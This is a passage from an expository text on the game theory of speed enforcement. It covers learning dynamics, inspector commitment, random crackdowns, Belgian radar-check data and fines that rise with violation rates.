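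Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, study multiplicative weights, the step-by-step version of the learning rule that favours actions with high accumulated payoffs. Like Flokas and colleagues, they follow a small set of starting points, but in discrete steps the volume of the set grows instead of staying constant. Most of their results concern zero-sum games, where they also find chaos, meaning that small differences between two starting points grow so fast that play becomes unpredictable. They prove that the instability extends to every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, which includes the speeding game.

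Whether strategies spiral away from the equilibrium can depend on when each side adjusts. Bailey and colleagues show that if the players in a zero-sum game take turns, each responding to the other's latest move, their strategies keep cycling at a bounded distance from the equilibrium. In the running example, small swings neither grow nor shrink if drivers adjust on Mondays and the police wait until Tuesday to see what drivers are doing.

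If the police react much faster than drivers, the swings disappear. Kolokoltsov and colleagues combine drivers who imitate each other with an inspector who always chooses the best level of enforcement for the current crime rate, and in their model behaviour settles at a mixed equilibrium. In the earlier overtime example, where one more check costs 5 + 25*y*, the police would set *y* = (40*x* − 5)/25 at every moment. When 40 per cent of drivers speed, the police check 44 per cent of them, speeding loses 24 on average and the violation rate falls. When 20 per cent speed, the police check only 12 per cent, speeding gains 8 and the rate rises. Enforcement never lags behind, so the violation rate can't overshoot 25 per cent. Cycles continue only if both sides react late, with patrols staying out after speeding has fallen and drivers still complying after the patrols have left.

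### Slightly noisy choices

The replicator equations also assume that drivers respond to an advantage however small it is and keep on responding for as long as it lasts. A smoothed best response is a more forgiving assumption. A person usually takes the better action but sometimes takes the worse one, and makes this mistake less often when it costs more. The usual formula for a driver is

$$\Pr(\text{violate})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(g-py)/T}}$$

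where *T* measures the noise. With *T* close to zero the driver almost always takes the better action, and with a very large *T* the driver might as well toss a coin. The police use the same formula with *rx* − *k* in place of *g* − *py*.

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, study a gradual version, in which players keep estimates of what each action is worth and update them from experience. It adds one term to the replicator equation:

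$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\left[g-py-T\ln\frac{x}{1-x}\right]$$

The new term pulls the violation rate towards one half, more strongly the further away it is, and the enforcement rate has a matching term. These terms act as the friction that the spring lacked. Kianercy and Galstyan prove that with any amount of noise, a cyclic game like this one has a single resting point, and that play approaches it from every starting point where both sides use both actions.

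| Noise *T* | Chance of taking an action worth 5 more | Violation rate at rest | Enforcement rate at rest | Swing left after one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | 0.217 | 0.213 | 56% |
| 2 | 92% | 0.189 | 0.229 | 30% |
| 10 | 62% | 0.134 | 0.386 | under 1% |

The table applies the equations to the running example. In the first row there is no friction, so the rates circle the equilibrium and never come to rest there. Even the small amount of noise in the second row removes nearly half of the swing in each cycle. (A fine that rises with the violation rate can damp the swings in a similar way.)

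The resting point is a quantal response equilibrium rather than the Nash equilibrium. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) uses this standard term. Police who choose noisily will check fewer than half of drivers only if checking has a lower average payoff than not checking, which requires a violation rate below 25 per cent. Drivers will comply more than half the time only if speeding loses money on average, which requires an enforcement rate above 20 per cent.

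Because of this, a higher fine reduces violations even after both rates have settled. With *T* = 2, doubling the fine to 200 lowers the enforcement rate from 0.229 to 0.117 and the violation rate from 0.189 to 0.149. Tsebelis's theorem relies on police being exactly indifferent between checking and not checking at a violation rate of 25 per cent, so that they will accept any level of enforcement. Noisy police cut their checks this much only if checking becomes clearly less worthwhile, which requires fewer drivers to speed. The effect is moderate and shrinks as the noise decreases.

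### Learning from the whole record

Drivers may also learn from how often they have seen patrols, without copying anyone. Kim and Kim simulated this with one driver and one police officer. In each round, both use the frequency of the other's actions in all earlier rounds as the probabilities for the current round, then choose the action with the higher expected payoff. With the payoffs ranked from 1 to 4, as earlier, the equilibrium has a violation rate of 0.25 and a patrol rate of 0.5.

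Over 1,000 rounds, the two recorded frequencies swung around these values in eight cycles. Kim and Kim point out that, at one game a day, this would be more than three years without reaching equilibrium. When they extended the run to 10,000 rounds, the fluctuations disappeared. They attribute this to arithmetic, since after 5,000 rounds one more observation hardly changes an average.

Game theorists call this learning process fictitious play, and George Brown and Julia Robinson showed in 1951 that in zero-sum games the recorded frequencies always converge to equilibrium. The speeding game isn't zero-sum, but for this purpose it can be converted into one. In the running example, multiplying the driver's payoffs by 2 and the police's by 5 makes the parts that depend on both sides' choices cancel. The rest can be balanced by adding to each side's payoffs an amount that its own choice doesn't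 affect. Neither change affects which action is best. The same conversion works for Kim and Kim's payoffs, so the theorem predicts their long-run result.

What converges, however, is the record of play. The players' actual choices remain all or nothing. Kim and Kim print the equations of their model, and a run with every count starting at 1 goes as follows around rounds 1,000 and 10,000:

| | Near round 1,000 | Near round 10,000 |
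|---|---|---|
| Rounds in a row in which the driver speeds | 49 | 169 |
| Rounds in a row in which the driver complies | 155 | 515 |
| Range of the recorded violation rate | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.26 |

As the game goes on, the recorded rate stays closer to 0.25, but the driver repeats the same behaviour for longer. At one game a day, a driver in the 27th year of this routine speeds every day for over five months and then complies for well over a year. An observer who saw only the running average would think the driver's behaviour had settled. According to *Preference graphs* (2025), fictitious play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games, while under replicator dynamics only the average over time does. For road safety, this contrast is smaller than it sounds, because fictitious play also converges only as an average.

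Kim and Kim also noticed that the recorded patrol rate was above 0.5 most of the time. The police are still patrolling when each of the driver's long spells of compliance begins, which raises the recorded rate for a while, and they then stay away until the excess is gone. In the run just described, they patrol in exactly half of the first 980 rounds (490), which doesn't support Kim and Kim's proposal that players with a high equilibrium probability inevitably exceed it.

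The convergence depends on perfect memory. When Kim and Kim made the players forget 10 per cent of what they remembered, the oscillations never stopped. With that loss in every round, play falls into a 17-round cycle in which the remembered violation rate moves between about 14 and 49 per cent. The driver speeds in 5 of the 17 rounds (29 per cent) and the police patrol in 10 (59 per cent), so even the averages differ from the equilibrium. Delays have a similar but weaker effect. When the players learned of each other's behaviour six rounds late, the cycles became longer and wider, and the frequencies took longer to settle.

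In another experiment, Kim and Kim raised the fine at round 500, lowering the driver's payoff for speeding past a patrol from 1 to 0. The equilibrium patrol rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4, and the equilibrium violation rate stayed at 0.25. But the recorded violation rate dropped below 0.25 and stayed low for about 250 rounds before it recovered. Kim and Kim consider this period critical for policy makers, and mention that higher penalties greatly reduced drunk driving in Korea. In the journal version, *A system dynamics model for a mixed-strategy game between police and driver* (1997), they again concluded that players shouldn't rely on the equilibrium when choosing what to do.

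The equations explain the 250 rounds. When the fine goes up, the driver remembers patrols in about half of all rounds, and under the new fine speeding is worthwhile only if that share is 40 per cent or less. An average over more than 500 rounds takes a long time to fall that far. In the run with all counts starting at 1, the driver complies until round 743, when the recorded violation rate has fallen to 18 per cent. With the old fine, the driver would have started speeding again after round 594. If the players forgot a tenth of the record in each round, three rounds without patrols would bring the remembered rate from 0.5 to below 0.4. A higher fine can therefore bring a period of better driving, as Kim and Kim say, but its length depends on how long drivers remember the old patrols, and few drivers would give a patrol they saw two years ago the same weight as one they saw last week.

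### Small populations, where chance can remove an action

The replicator equations allow a violation rate of 0.0002, but in a town with 1,000 drivers that would be a fifth of a driver. When people are counted individually, a rare action can disappear by chance, and if everybody only copies others, it can't return because nobody is left to copy. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, one action on each side always dies out eventually. To find out which, they ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of payoffs, most of them with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. At the start of these, half the citizens were offending and half the inspectors were inspecting.

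Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was very high, and also when it was barely larger than the gain from the crime. With penalties in between, everybody usually offended. Raising a low penalty could therefore greatly increase crime. This contradicts Tsebelis's conclusion that the penalty doesn't affect crime, but it doesn't support the simple view that more punishment means less crime either.

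The orbits explain most of this. In the model, one driver and one inspector reconsider at each step, so each of the 100 inspectors gets ten chances for every one that a driver gets. The conserved quantity changes accordingly: the exponents of *y* and 1 − *y*, which are *g* and *p* − *g*, have to be multiplied by 0.1. For the running example, starting with half of the drivers speeding and half of the inspectors checking, the orbits lead to these results:

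| Fine | What first falls below one person | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Inspectors who don't check | Every driver is checked, and speeding slowly dies out |
| 100 | Inspectors who check | Nobody is checked, and everybody speeds |
| 1,000 | Drivers who speed | Nobody speeds |

With a fine of 1,000, a speeder who gets caught is almost certain to copy a law-abiding driver, while inspectors have much less at stake and rarely change what they do. They therefore keep checking long after speeding has stopped being worth the risk, and the number of speeders falls as low as 0.16. With a fine of 100, the number of speeders never falls below 62, but the number of inspectors who check later falls to 0.23. With a fine of 22, speeding is worth the risk unless more than nine in ten inspectors are checking, so speeding stays common and every inspector learns that checking is worthwhile. The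 fine changes the shape of the orbit and which edge of the square it comes closest to, but not the equilibrium violation rate.

A high fine works this way only if it is also large compared with the inspectors' stakes. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that a penalty many times larger than the gain did little to suppress crime if both were small in absolute terms.

When inspectors are very scarce, the outcome depends on how many drivers speed at the start, not on the drivers' payoffs. With 10 inspectors and 1,000 drivers, each inspector reconsiders a hundred times as often as each driver, so the inspectors all end up doing the same thing before drivers have changed much. If 10 per cent of drivers speed at the start, a check loses money, so the inspectors soon all stop checking and then everybody starts speeding. If 50 per cent speed at the start, the inspectors all begin to check and speeding dies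 out. The threshold is the familiar *k*/*r*, or 25 per cent, and the fine does not affect it.

This is hard to take as a forecast for a real town. The inspectors react quickly in the model because there are few of them and one gets a turn at every step, but a small police force doesn't necessarily revise its plans more often than a large one. The final states are also strange. Once the low fine has ended violations, every inspector keeps checking forever, at a cost of 10 per check, because there is no idle colleague to copy. In the town where everybody speeds, no inspector ever makes a check, even though a single check would leave that inspector 30 better off.

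None of the four corners of the square is an equilibrium, so none of these states would last if people occasionally tried something nobody around them was doing. Suppose one inspector in a hundred makes a check now and then out of curiosity. When everybody speeds, that inspector does better than the others, so they start checking too, and drivers begin to slow down. The extinction of a behavior is then only a phase in a cycle. The fine could still affect how long the town spends in each phase, but it couldn't end speeding permanently.

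Chance also pushes behaviour towards extremes in models without extinction. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) adds random shocks to the payoffs that players observe while they learn, under a family of rules that includes the replicator dynamics. In any game, and with any amount of noise, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy within a finite time and keeps coming back to one. Play can settle only at a pure equilibrium. The speeding game has none, so the two sides keep moving, at irregular intervals, between near-universal speeding and near-universal compliance, and between heavy patrols and hardly any. Unlike the noise in smoothed best responses, which draws people back towards the middle by making them use both actions, these shocks move the rates from one orbit to another until they come close to the extremes.

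The outcome also depends on who copies whom. Ishikawa and Fontanari let any driver compare payoffs with any other, but people mostly hear about fines from neighbours and colleagues. *Environmental Policy Regulation and Corporate Compliance* (2018) compares the two arrangements for firms that may pollute and auditors who may shirk. When everybody mixes with everybody, the shares of polluters and shirking auditors oscillate indefinitely. When firms and auditors have fixed places in a spatial network, the oscillations can continue, but for some inspection costs the system settles into a lasting state in which the country escapes pollution. If inspection costs too much, auditing becomes ineffective and the few firms that comply are driven out.

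## Choosing an enforcement rate in advance and keeping to it

Violations and enforcement rise and fall in cycles because drivers and police react to each other, so the police can end the cycle by keeping their enforcement rate fixed. Suppose they announce that they will check 21 per cent of drivers, and do so however many are speeding. A driver who speeds then gains 20 and expects to lose 21, so complying is slightly better. It remains better a month later because the police keep checking at the same rate, even though they find nobody to fine.

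In game theory, commitment means that one side fixes its strategy first, the other side learns it and responds, and the first side doesn't revise it afterwards. Over 1,000 trips, police who commit to checking 21 per cent of them make 210 checks, compared with 200 in the mixed equilibrium, and there are 250 fewer violations.

Drivers have to know the rate, though. If they only copy whoever is doing better, the share who speed falls very slowly when speeding is only slightly worse than complying. Starting from 25 per cent, with one comparison per driver each week, the share takes more than five years to fall to 1 per cent at an enforcement rate of 0.21, but only about half a year at 0.3. Police who can't make the rate known to drivers may therefore need a higher one, such as 0.3, which costs them 3 per driver instead of 2.1.

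### Inspectors who announce the odds

In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance. The other side has already promised to obey the rule, so it can't openly threaten to break it. The player who commits first is often called a Stackelberg leader, after the economist who modeled one firm choosing its output before its rival. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) likewise regard leadership as a natural fit for inspections.

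The outcome depends heavily on which side commits first. If all drivers could commit to speeding on slightly fewer than a quarter of their trips, checks would lose money and the police would stop making them. Drivers would then gain almost 5 per trip, compared with 0 in the mixed equilibrium. But no motorists' association could announce such a plan, and a single driver's promise would not affect the patrols.

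At an enforcement rate of exactly 0.2, drivers are indifferent, so it isn't obvious why they should comply. Von Stengel gives the usual argument that they would, provided the inspector prefers compliance. If drivers did anything else at 0.2, the inspector could raise the rate by a tiny amount and make compliance strictly better for them. But no rate above 0.2 can be the inspector's best choice, since a slightly lower one would also secure compliance with less enforcement. The only consistent solution is therefore a rate of exactly 0.2 with full compliance. In practice the police would set the rate above 0.2 to leave a margin.

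Von Stengel applies the idea to the game with few inspections and many periods. In this version, the other side may violate several times, for a different reward each time, and the game ends if the inspector catches a violation. The inspector uses a "roulette wheel" with known odds to decide in each period whether to inspect.

Suppose a trucker wants to make one overloaded run in the next three nights, and the highway authority can open its weigh station on only one of those nights. A successful run gains the trucker 20 and costs the authority 20 in road damage. If the authority catches the overloaded truck, the trucker loses 80 and the authority loses 10. After each night the trucker knows whether the station was open.

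The authority should open the station with probability 1/7 on the first night, 1/7 on the second and 5/7 on the third. These odds are the same with and without commitment, and the trucker gains about 5.7 on average in both cases. What changes is when the trucker takes the risk:

| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded run on the first night | 40% of the time | never |
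| Overloaded run after the station has opened | yes, if not yet made | yes |
| Average loss to the authority | 16 | 5.7 |

When the authority commits to its rate in advance, the trucker keeps to the limit until the authority has used its inspection, then overloads the next night. He can overload only if the station opens on one of the first two nights, which happens two times in seven. The authority never catches anybody, but its losses fall by almost two thirds. It can't prevent the remaining violations because it has too few inspections.

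The odds also don't depend on how many violations the other side is planning, so an inspector doesn't need to find out about violations on nights without an inspection, which would be hard to do. Ferguson and Melolidakis similarly describe Maschler's solution as one in which both sides play as they would in a zero-sum game based on the violator's payoffs. The inspector only needs to find the schedule that keeps the violator's payoff as low as possible.

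### When the police would rather let people speed

In these models the inspector always prefers compliance to a caught violation, because a violation means that the inspection system has failed. Police in the running example prefer the catch, because they gain 30 from it after the cost of the check and nothing when every driver obeys the limit. If speeding did no harm, they would do best to commit to a rate just *below* 0.2, so that everybody speeds and they catch almost one driver in five.

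Suppose each violation also causes harm that lowers the police's payoff by *h*, whether or not they catch the driver. A rate just above 0.2 makes all drivers comply and costs about 10 × 0.2 = 2 per driver. A rate just below 0.2 lets everybody speed and brings in about 30 × 0.2 − *h* = 6 − *h* per driver. No other rate does better than both, because extra checks above 0.2 deter nobody else, and below 0.2 each extra check earns another 30.

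Deterrence is the better plan if −2 is greater than 6 − *h*, which means that *h* must exceed 8. The next table compares the police's average payoff per driver under the two plans with their payoff in the mixed equilibrium:

| Harm from a violation | Deter everybody | Let everybody speed | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| 8 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 20 | −2 | −14 | −5 |
| 50 | −2 | −44 | −12.5 |

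Committing to an enforcement rate in advance gains the police 10.5 per driver when the harm from speeding is 50, but nothing when the harm is exactly 8. With a harm of 8 and an enforcement rate of 0.2, the police are equally well off whether or not drivers speed, so they gain nothing by influencing that choice. Drivers' average payoff is about zero in every case.

For general payoffs, the police choose deterrence if

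$$h>\frac{rg}{p}$$

The fine affects which plan is better, but the cost of a check doesn't, because both plans use practically the same number of checks. If the harm is 6 and the fine is 100, the police let everybody speed. If the fine rises to 200, a rate just above 0.1 deters drivers and leaves the police with −1, compared with 3 − 6 = −3 if they let everybody speed. Doubling the fine therefore cuts speeding from 100 per cent to zero, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's objection to Tsebelis would suggest. Becker's advice to check rarely and punish heavily also makes sense here, because Becker's state keeps to its chosen rate.

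### Rewards that increase violations

In the same condition, a higher reward for a catch favours letting people speed. Suppose the harm is 10, so the police deter everybody. The government wants stricter enforcement and raises the reward from 40 to 60. This raises the threshold for the harm from 8 to 12, and speeding rises from zero to 100 per cent. The police now do better by letting everybody speed, which gives them 0.2 × 50 − 10 = 0, than by deterring everybody, which gives them −2.

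Andreozzi found in 2004 that when the inspector can commit, stronger incentives to enforce the law make violations more frequent. Without commitment, the higher reward lowers the equilibrium violation rate from 25 to about 17 per cent.

The effect doesn't depend on all drivers having the same gain. Let drivers' gains range evenly from 0 to 40 again, and let the harm be 16. The police now choose the enforcement rate that gives them the highest average payoff once drivers have responded:

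| Reward for a catch | Violation rate without commitment | Violation rate with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 80 | 12.5% | 31.25% |

With a reward of 40, committed police check 35 per cent of drivers, so they expect 0.35 × 40 = 14 in rewards from each additional speeder. That is less than the harm of 16, so they check more often than they would without commitment to reduce speeding. With a reward of 80, they check 27.5 per cent and expect 22 from each additional speeder. That is more than the harm, so they keep enforcement low enough not to deter speeding.

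A police force that depends on revenue from tickets, as Ferguson's did, might behave like this. The result means that a force which can plan ahead should be judged by the number of violations, not the number of catches, though governments should still care how hard the police work. If the police in the running example got nothing for a catch and couldn't commit to a rate, they would never check, and everybody would speed. If they could commit, they would deter everybody whenever the harm was greater than the cost of 2.

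### Keeping the promise when nobody is speeding

Once everybody complies, the patrols look like a waste of money. The police make 210 checks in every 1,000 trips, at a cost of 2,100, and catch nobody. A new police chief who looked only at this month's figures would cancel the patrols. Drivers would keep complying until they found out, and then they would start speeding.

Announcing an enforcement rate changes nothing unless something stops the police from abandoning it, because drivers who expect them to abandon it have no reason to believe the announcement. Von Stengel makes the same point about the recursive game, where the inspector would prefer not to inspect someone who is certain to comply.

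One way to keep an enforcement agency to its chosen rate is to make abandoning it unprofitable. A speed camera costs a lot to install but very little to run, so switching it off when everybody is complying saves almost nothing. Cheap checks would also reduce violations even if the agency made no commitment. In the mixed equilibrium, the violation rate would fall to 0.25 per cent if each check cost 0.1 instead of 10. However, drivers learn where a fixed camera is, slow down for it and speed up again afterwards.

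Police can also allocate patrols by lot, so that nobody decides each day where to send them. Suppose a region has 100 stretches of road, and a patrol checks every car on its stretch. Each morning the police draw 21 stretches at random and send a patrol to each, so a driver on any stretch faces a 21 per cent risk of being checked. Earlier catches don't affect the draw, so a quiet week doesn't lead to fewer patrols.

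The draw should be open to outside checks, because drivers can't easily verify the odds themselves. Someone who drives the same stretch for 100 days should see a patrol on about 21 of them, but the number will often be four higher or lower by chance. If the police secretly halved their patrols, the driver would need months to be reasonably sure. A journalist who could watch the draw and compare it with the patrols would know within days. But the police should keep the result secret from drivers until the end of the day, because drivers who knew which 21 stretches had patrols would speed on the other 79.

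A schedule fixed in advance serves a similar purpose. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) describes how police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders planned their radar checks at least a month ahead, so the officer who drew up the schedule couldn't react to the weather or to a sudden change in driving. The planned checks apparently always took place. To protect its reputation with drivers it will meet again, a police force may also keep to the rate it announced.

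### When it pays to react

Police can sometimes do better without committing to an enforcement rate. If the police in the running example could see who was speeding before they paid for a check, they would check every speeder and nobody else. Drivers would know this and comply, and the police would spend nothing, compared with 2 per driver under commitment. Illegal parking is a violation of this kind, since a traffic warden can see it before deciding whether to have the car towed.

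*Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) develops this objection to the view that only the inspector can lead. Offenders can move first by committing the offence, without announcing a plan, if the authority can observe it and decide afterwards how hard to investigate. In the paper's model, the authority can commit only to the same level of investigation for every offence, large or small, and solving a case undoes part of the harm, for example by returning stolen goods.

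Committing to one enforcement rate can lead to larger losses than deciding case by case. Suppose a thief can take goods worth up to 90, each additional unit is worth less to the thief than the last, and a thief who gets caught only has to give the goods back. Catching the thief with probability *q* costs the police 90*q*². If the police commit to one probability for all thefts, the thief takes everything, because taking less wouldn't reduce the risk. Their best choice is then a probability of one half, which gives a total loss of 67.5 in goods and police costs. If they decide after seeing the size of the theft, they investigate large thefts harder, so the thief takes less to attract less attention. When the value of the goods to the thief falls steadily from 2 for the first unit to nothing for the 90th, the thief takes 60, the police catch the thief one time in three, and the total loss is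 50.

Flexibility helps the authority in this example because the punishment is weak. Leshem and Tabbach show that the authority does better by waiting if the sanction is low enough, since a promise of investigation then deters very little. It does better by committing if the cost of an additional investigation rises only slowly. They also suggest that their model helps explain the rise in violence after the Mexican president Felipe Calderón began a campaign against drug trafficking in 2006, but that rise has too many other possible explanations for this one case to be much of a test.

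The case for flexibility is weaker for speeding. The offence is over in minutes, and a patrol has to be there to see it. The police can therefore react only to earlier speeding, which leads back to the cycle.

### Concentrating checks on some drivers

Police who can check only 10 per cent of drivers deter nobody who gains 20 from speeding, even if they commit to that rate in advance. They may still reduce speeding by announcing that they will check slightly more than 20 per cent of drivers on about half of the roads and none on the rest. Speeding then stops on the roads with checks and continues on the others, so the overall violation rate falls from 100 to about 50 per cent with the same number of officers.

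Eeckhout and colleagues call this a random crackdown. It is random because the drivers in the crackdown group are no more likely to speed than anyone else. The police publicise it because drivers have to know which group they are in. If the police kept the choice of roads secret, every driver would face an average risk of 10 per cent and everybody would speed. Police who can check 21 per cent should instead spread their checks evenly and keep the locations secret.

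Their own example has 100 citizens and enough police for 50 checks. Half of the citizens never commit a crime, and the other half do unless they are certain to get caught. If the police pick people at random, everyone has a one-in-two chance of being checked. That deters nobody, so 50 people commit a crime. Suppose that half of each type have brown eyes and half blue. If the police check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 crime-prone people with blue eyes offend, and the crime rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent. With a 51st check, the police could add one more person to the crackdown group, which would reduce the expected crime rate to 24.5 per cent.

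Whether concentrating enforcement helps depends on how the violation rate falls as the enforcement rate rises. On a graph of this relationship, the police can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the curve by checking some drivers at one point's enforcement rate and the rest at the other's. If the line is below the curve at the average enforcement rate their resources allow, a crackdown on one group leads to fewer violations than checking everyone at the same rate. Two groups are always enough to reach the lowest possible violation rate.

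The next table applies this to police who can check 10 per cent of drivers, with a fine of 100 and an average gain of 20:

| Drivers' gains from speeding | Violation rate with even checking | Best plan | Violation rate with best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 100% | Check half of drivers at 20%, the rest never | 50% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 40 | 75% | Even checking, or a crackdown | 75% |
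| Half 5, half 35 | 50% | Check one in six drivers at 35%, the rest at 5% | 42% |

The rates in the plans have to be very slightly higher for drivers to strictly prefer to comply. In the last row, a 5 per cent risk is enough to deter drivers who gain 5, so the police shouldn't leave the remaining roads unpatrolled. If they put all their checks into the crackdown, they could cover only 29 per cent of drivers at the higher rate, and 71 per cent would speed. If they could check only 5 per cent of these drivers in total, they would do best to spread the checks evenly.

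Police with more officers should extend a crackdown to more drivers rather than check the same drivers more often. In the first row, police who could check 15 per cent of drivers would apply the 20 per cent rate to three quarters of all drivers. Checking the original half more often would achieve nothing, because those drivers already comply.

Crackdowns also need commitment, because somebody has to assign officers to the crackdown roads and keep them there. Those officers find nobody to fine, while on the other roads every driver is speeding and each check would earn them 30. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating Deterrence Effects Using Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2004), showed that crackdowns would not arise if each officer decided independently where to work and tried to make as many arrests as possible.

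Drivers must not be able to switch groups easily either. In the eye colour example they can't, but a driver who hears about checks on one road may take another. The crackdown then moves some of the speeding elsewhere.

### Announced radar checks in Belgium

Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory with police records from Eastern Flanders for 2000 to mid-2003. The police had two radar machines for three motorways, which they divided into five sections. They announced some checks in newspapers, on the radio and internet, and in local shops and restaurants, and made others without notice. Each announcement gave a section and a six-hour period, but not the direction of traffic, the exact place or the length of the check. The police usually hid the machine.

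During an announced period, a machine was out for about three of the six hours and covered one of the two directions, so a driver's risk of passing it was roughly one in four. Without an announcement, the risk was 1 or 2 per cent. The machines recorded every passing vehicle, so the data show what share of drivers sped with and without an announcement. They cover about 6.5 million vehicles and 206,146 tickets. The speed limit on these motorways was 120 km/h, and drivers got a ticket from 136 km/h.

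The main estimates come from statistical models that allow for traffic density, visibility, rush hours, holidays, the day of the week, the month and the year:

| Motorway | Average risk without announcement | Average risk with announcement | Share speeding without announcement | Fall in speeding with announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 0.8% | 20% | about 3% | 5.0 to 15.5% |
| A14 | 1.7% | 24% | 5% | 8.0 to 9.6% |

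The falls are relative to the share of drivers who sped without an announcement. On the A10, for example, a fall of 15.5 per cent means that about 2.6 per cent of drivers sped instead of 3.1 per cent. On the R4, a short motorway that carried little of the recorded traffic, the estimated fall was only 1.9 to 3.8 per cent.

Drivers responded, but not much given that their risk rose more than tenfold. In the running example, an increase from 1 to 24 per cent would stop all speeding. Many of the Belgian speeders may have gained much more from speeding than they expected to lose, even at the higher risk. Others may not have heard the announcement, in which case the figures understate the response of drivers who had.

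Avoidance is unlikely to explain much of the fall. The alternatives to the motorways were country roads with traffic lights and limits of 50 to 90 km/h. Slowing down by 20 km/h over a 40-kilometre section added only about three minutes to a trip, so a detour or a long wait made little sense. Eeckhout and colleagues also found no drop in speeding on the other roads during announced checks. This counts against some criminologists' argument that crackdowns work by making drivers everywhere overestimate their risk.

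The Belgian police didn't keep the fines, and their stated aim was to deter speeding. Each ticket cost about $0.50 to process, and their budget limited the number of tickets more than the number of checks. Eeckhout and colleagues used the estimates to work out what 10,000 more tickets would achieve. In one version for the A10, the extra tickets would let the police extend announced checks to about 1.8 million more vehicles. About 3.1 per cent of those drivers would otherwise speed, and the announcement would deter 6.5 per cent of those speeders, or roughly 3,600 people.

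They took 4,000 deterred drivers as typical, each slowing down by 8 km/h for 40 kilometres, and calculated that 10,000 tickets prevent about 0.0008 deaths. The tickets cost $5,000 to process, and the drivers lose time worth $670. These costs are justified if preventing a death is worth at least $6.8 million, near the top of the $3 to $7 million range they cite from earlier research. They concluded that the level of enforcement was close to efficient. However, they assumed that speeders have the same risk of death as an average driver and left out non-fatal injuries, so the calculation probably undervalues additional checks.

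The records also fit three predictions of the crackdown theory, although none is a demanding test. First, drivers almost always faced either a high or a low risk, but any system in which the police either announce a check or don't would tend to produce this pattern. Second, when the ticket budget more than doubled between 2000 and 2002, the share of possible periods with announced checks rose from 1.2 to 6.2 per cent, while the risk during an announced check on the A14 stayed near one in four. This is better evidence, since the police could have spent the money on longer checks instead. Third, the police issued more tickets per passing driver during announced periods. Eeckhout and colleagues admit that this prediction could have failed only if announcements had made drivers about ten times less likely to speed.

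None of this shows that crackdowns reduced speeding more than even checking would have. The case for a crackdown depends on how drivers behave at enforcement levels between the two that the police used, and the records don't cover those levels. To find out, the police could spread the same number of checks evenly over a few months and count how many drivers sped. On the A14 in 2002, this would have meant a constant risk of roughly 3 per cent.

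## Making fines respond to violations, and using repeated contact

Police who can't commit to an enforcement rate may still be able to stop the cycle if the fine depends on how many people break the rule. Suppose the fine is 50 when nobody speeds and rises by 2 for each percentage point of drivers who do. It is then 100 at the equilibrium violation rate of 25 per cent, and 250 if everybody speeds. In general,

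$$p(x)=p_0+sx$$

where *p*₀ is the starting fine and *s* is the slope, here 50 and 200.

When speeding increases, a fine that rises with violations makes speeding less attractive immediately, whereas a fixed fine does so only after the police send out more patrols.

### Friction from fines and from costs

The replicator equations become

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\left[g-(p_0+sx)y\right],\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=y(1-y)(rx-k)$$

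The equilibrium is still at a violation rate of 0.25 and an enforcement rate of 20/100 = 0.2. Let *u* and *v* again be the small deviations of the two rates from it. Then

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-7.5\,u-18.75\,v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=6.4\,u$$

The new term, −7.5*u*, equals −*sy*\**x*\*(1 − *x*\*)*u*. With a fixed fine, both diagonal entries of the linearised system are zero, and this term makes one of them negative. It damps excess violations, like friction on the spring. The eigenvalues are now −3.75 ± 10.29*i*, and their negative real part turns the closed orbit into an inward spiral.

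A steeper fine damps the swings faster. All the fines in the next table are 100 at the equilibrium:

| Fine when nobody speeds | Rise per percentage point of speeders | Swing left after one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 90 | 0.4 | 65% |
| 75 | 1 | 34% |
| 50 | 2 | 10% |
| 0 | 4 | under 1% |

Large swings die out too. Take the quantity *H* that a fixed fine of 100 keeps constant. Under the rising fine, it changes according to

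$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln H=r\,s\,y\,(x-x^*)^2$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so the quantity that used to stay constant as the two rates changed now increases until they reach the equilibrium, where it is highest. If everybody adjusts in weekly steps, the friction also has to outweigh the growth that the steps cause. At the earlier speed of adjustment, a rise of 0.4 per percentage point is barely enough.

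The rising fine steadies the violation rate but doesn't lower it, because the police still break even on a check when a quarter of drivers speed, whatever the fine. If the government keeps the starting fine at 50 and doubles the slope to 400, the fine at equilibrium is 150, the police check 13 per cent of drivers instead of 20, and a quarter of drivers still speed.

This changes if the police keep part of the fine. Suppose they get 40 per cent of it, and the fine starts at 100 and rises by 2 for each percentage point of the violation rate. The violation rate then settles at about 18 per cent, where the fine is 137. A fixed fine of 137 would give the same equilibrium, so the reduction in violations comes from the level of the fine at equilibrium, while the slope makes that equilibrium stable.

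Inspection costs that rise with the amount of checking work in the same way, from the other side. In the overtime example, one more check costs 5 + 25*y*, so the enforcement equation becomes

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=y(1-y)(40x-5-25y)$$

Near the equilibrium, overtime costs add −4*v* to the equation for enforcement. Even with a fixed fine, they leave only 31 per cent of a swing after one cycle. Combined with the fine that starts at 50 and rises by 2, they leave less than 4 per cent. A police force that pays overtime for its extra patrols may therefore see smaller swings than the basic model predicts, even if nobody planned it.

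### Simulations of cyclists and ride-hailing drivers

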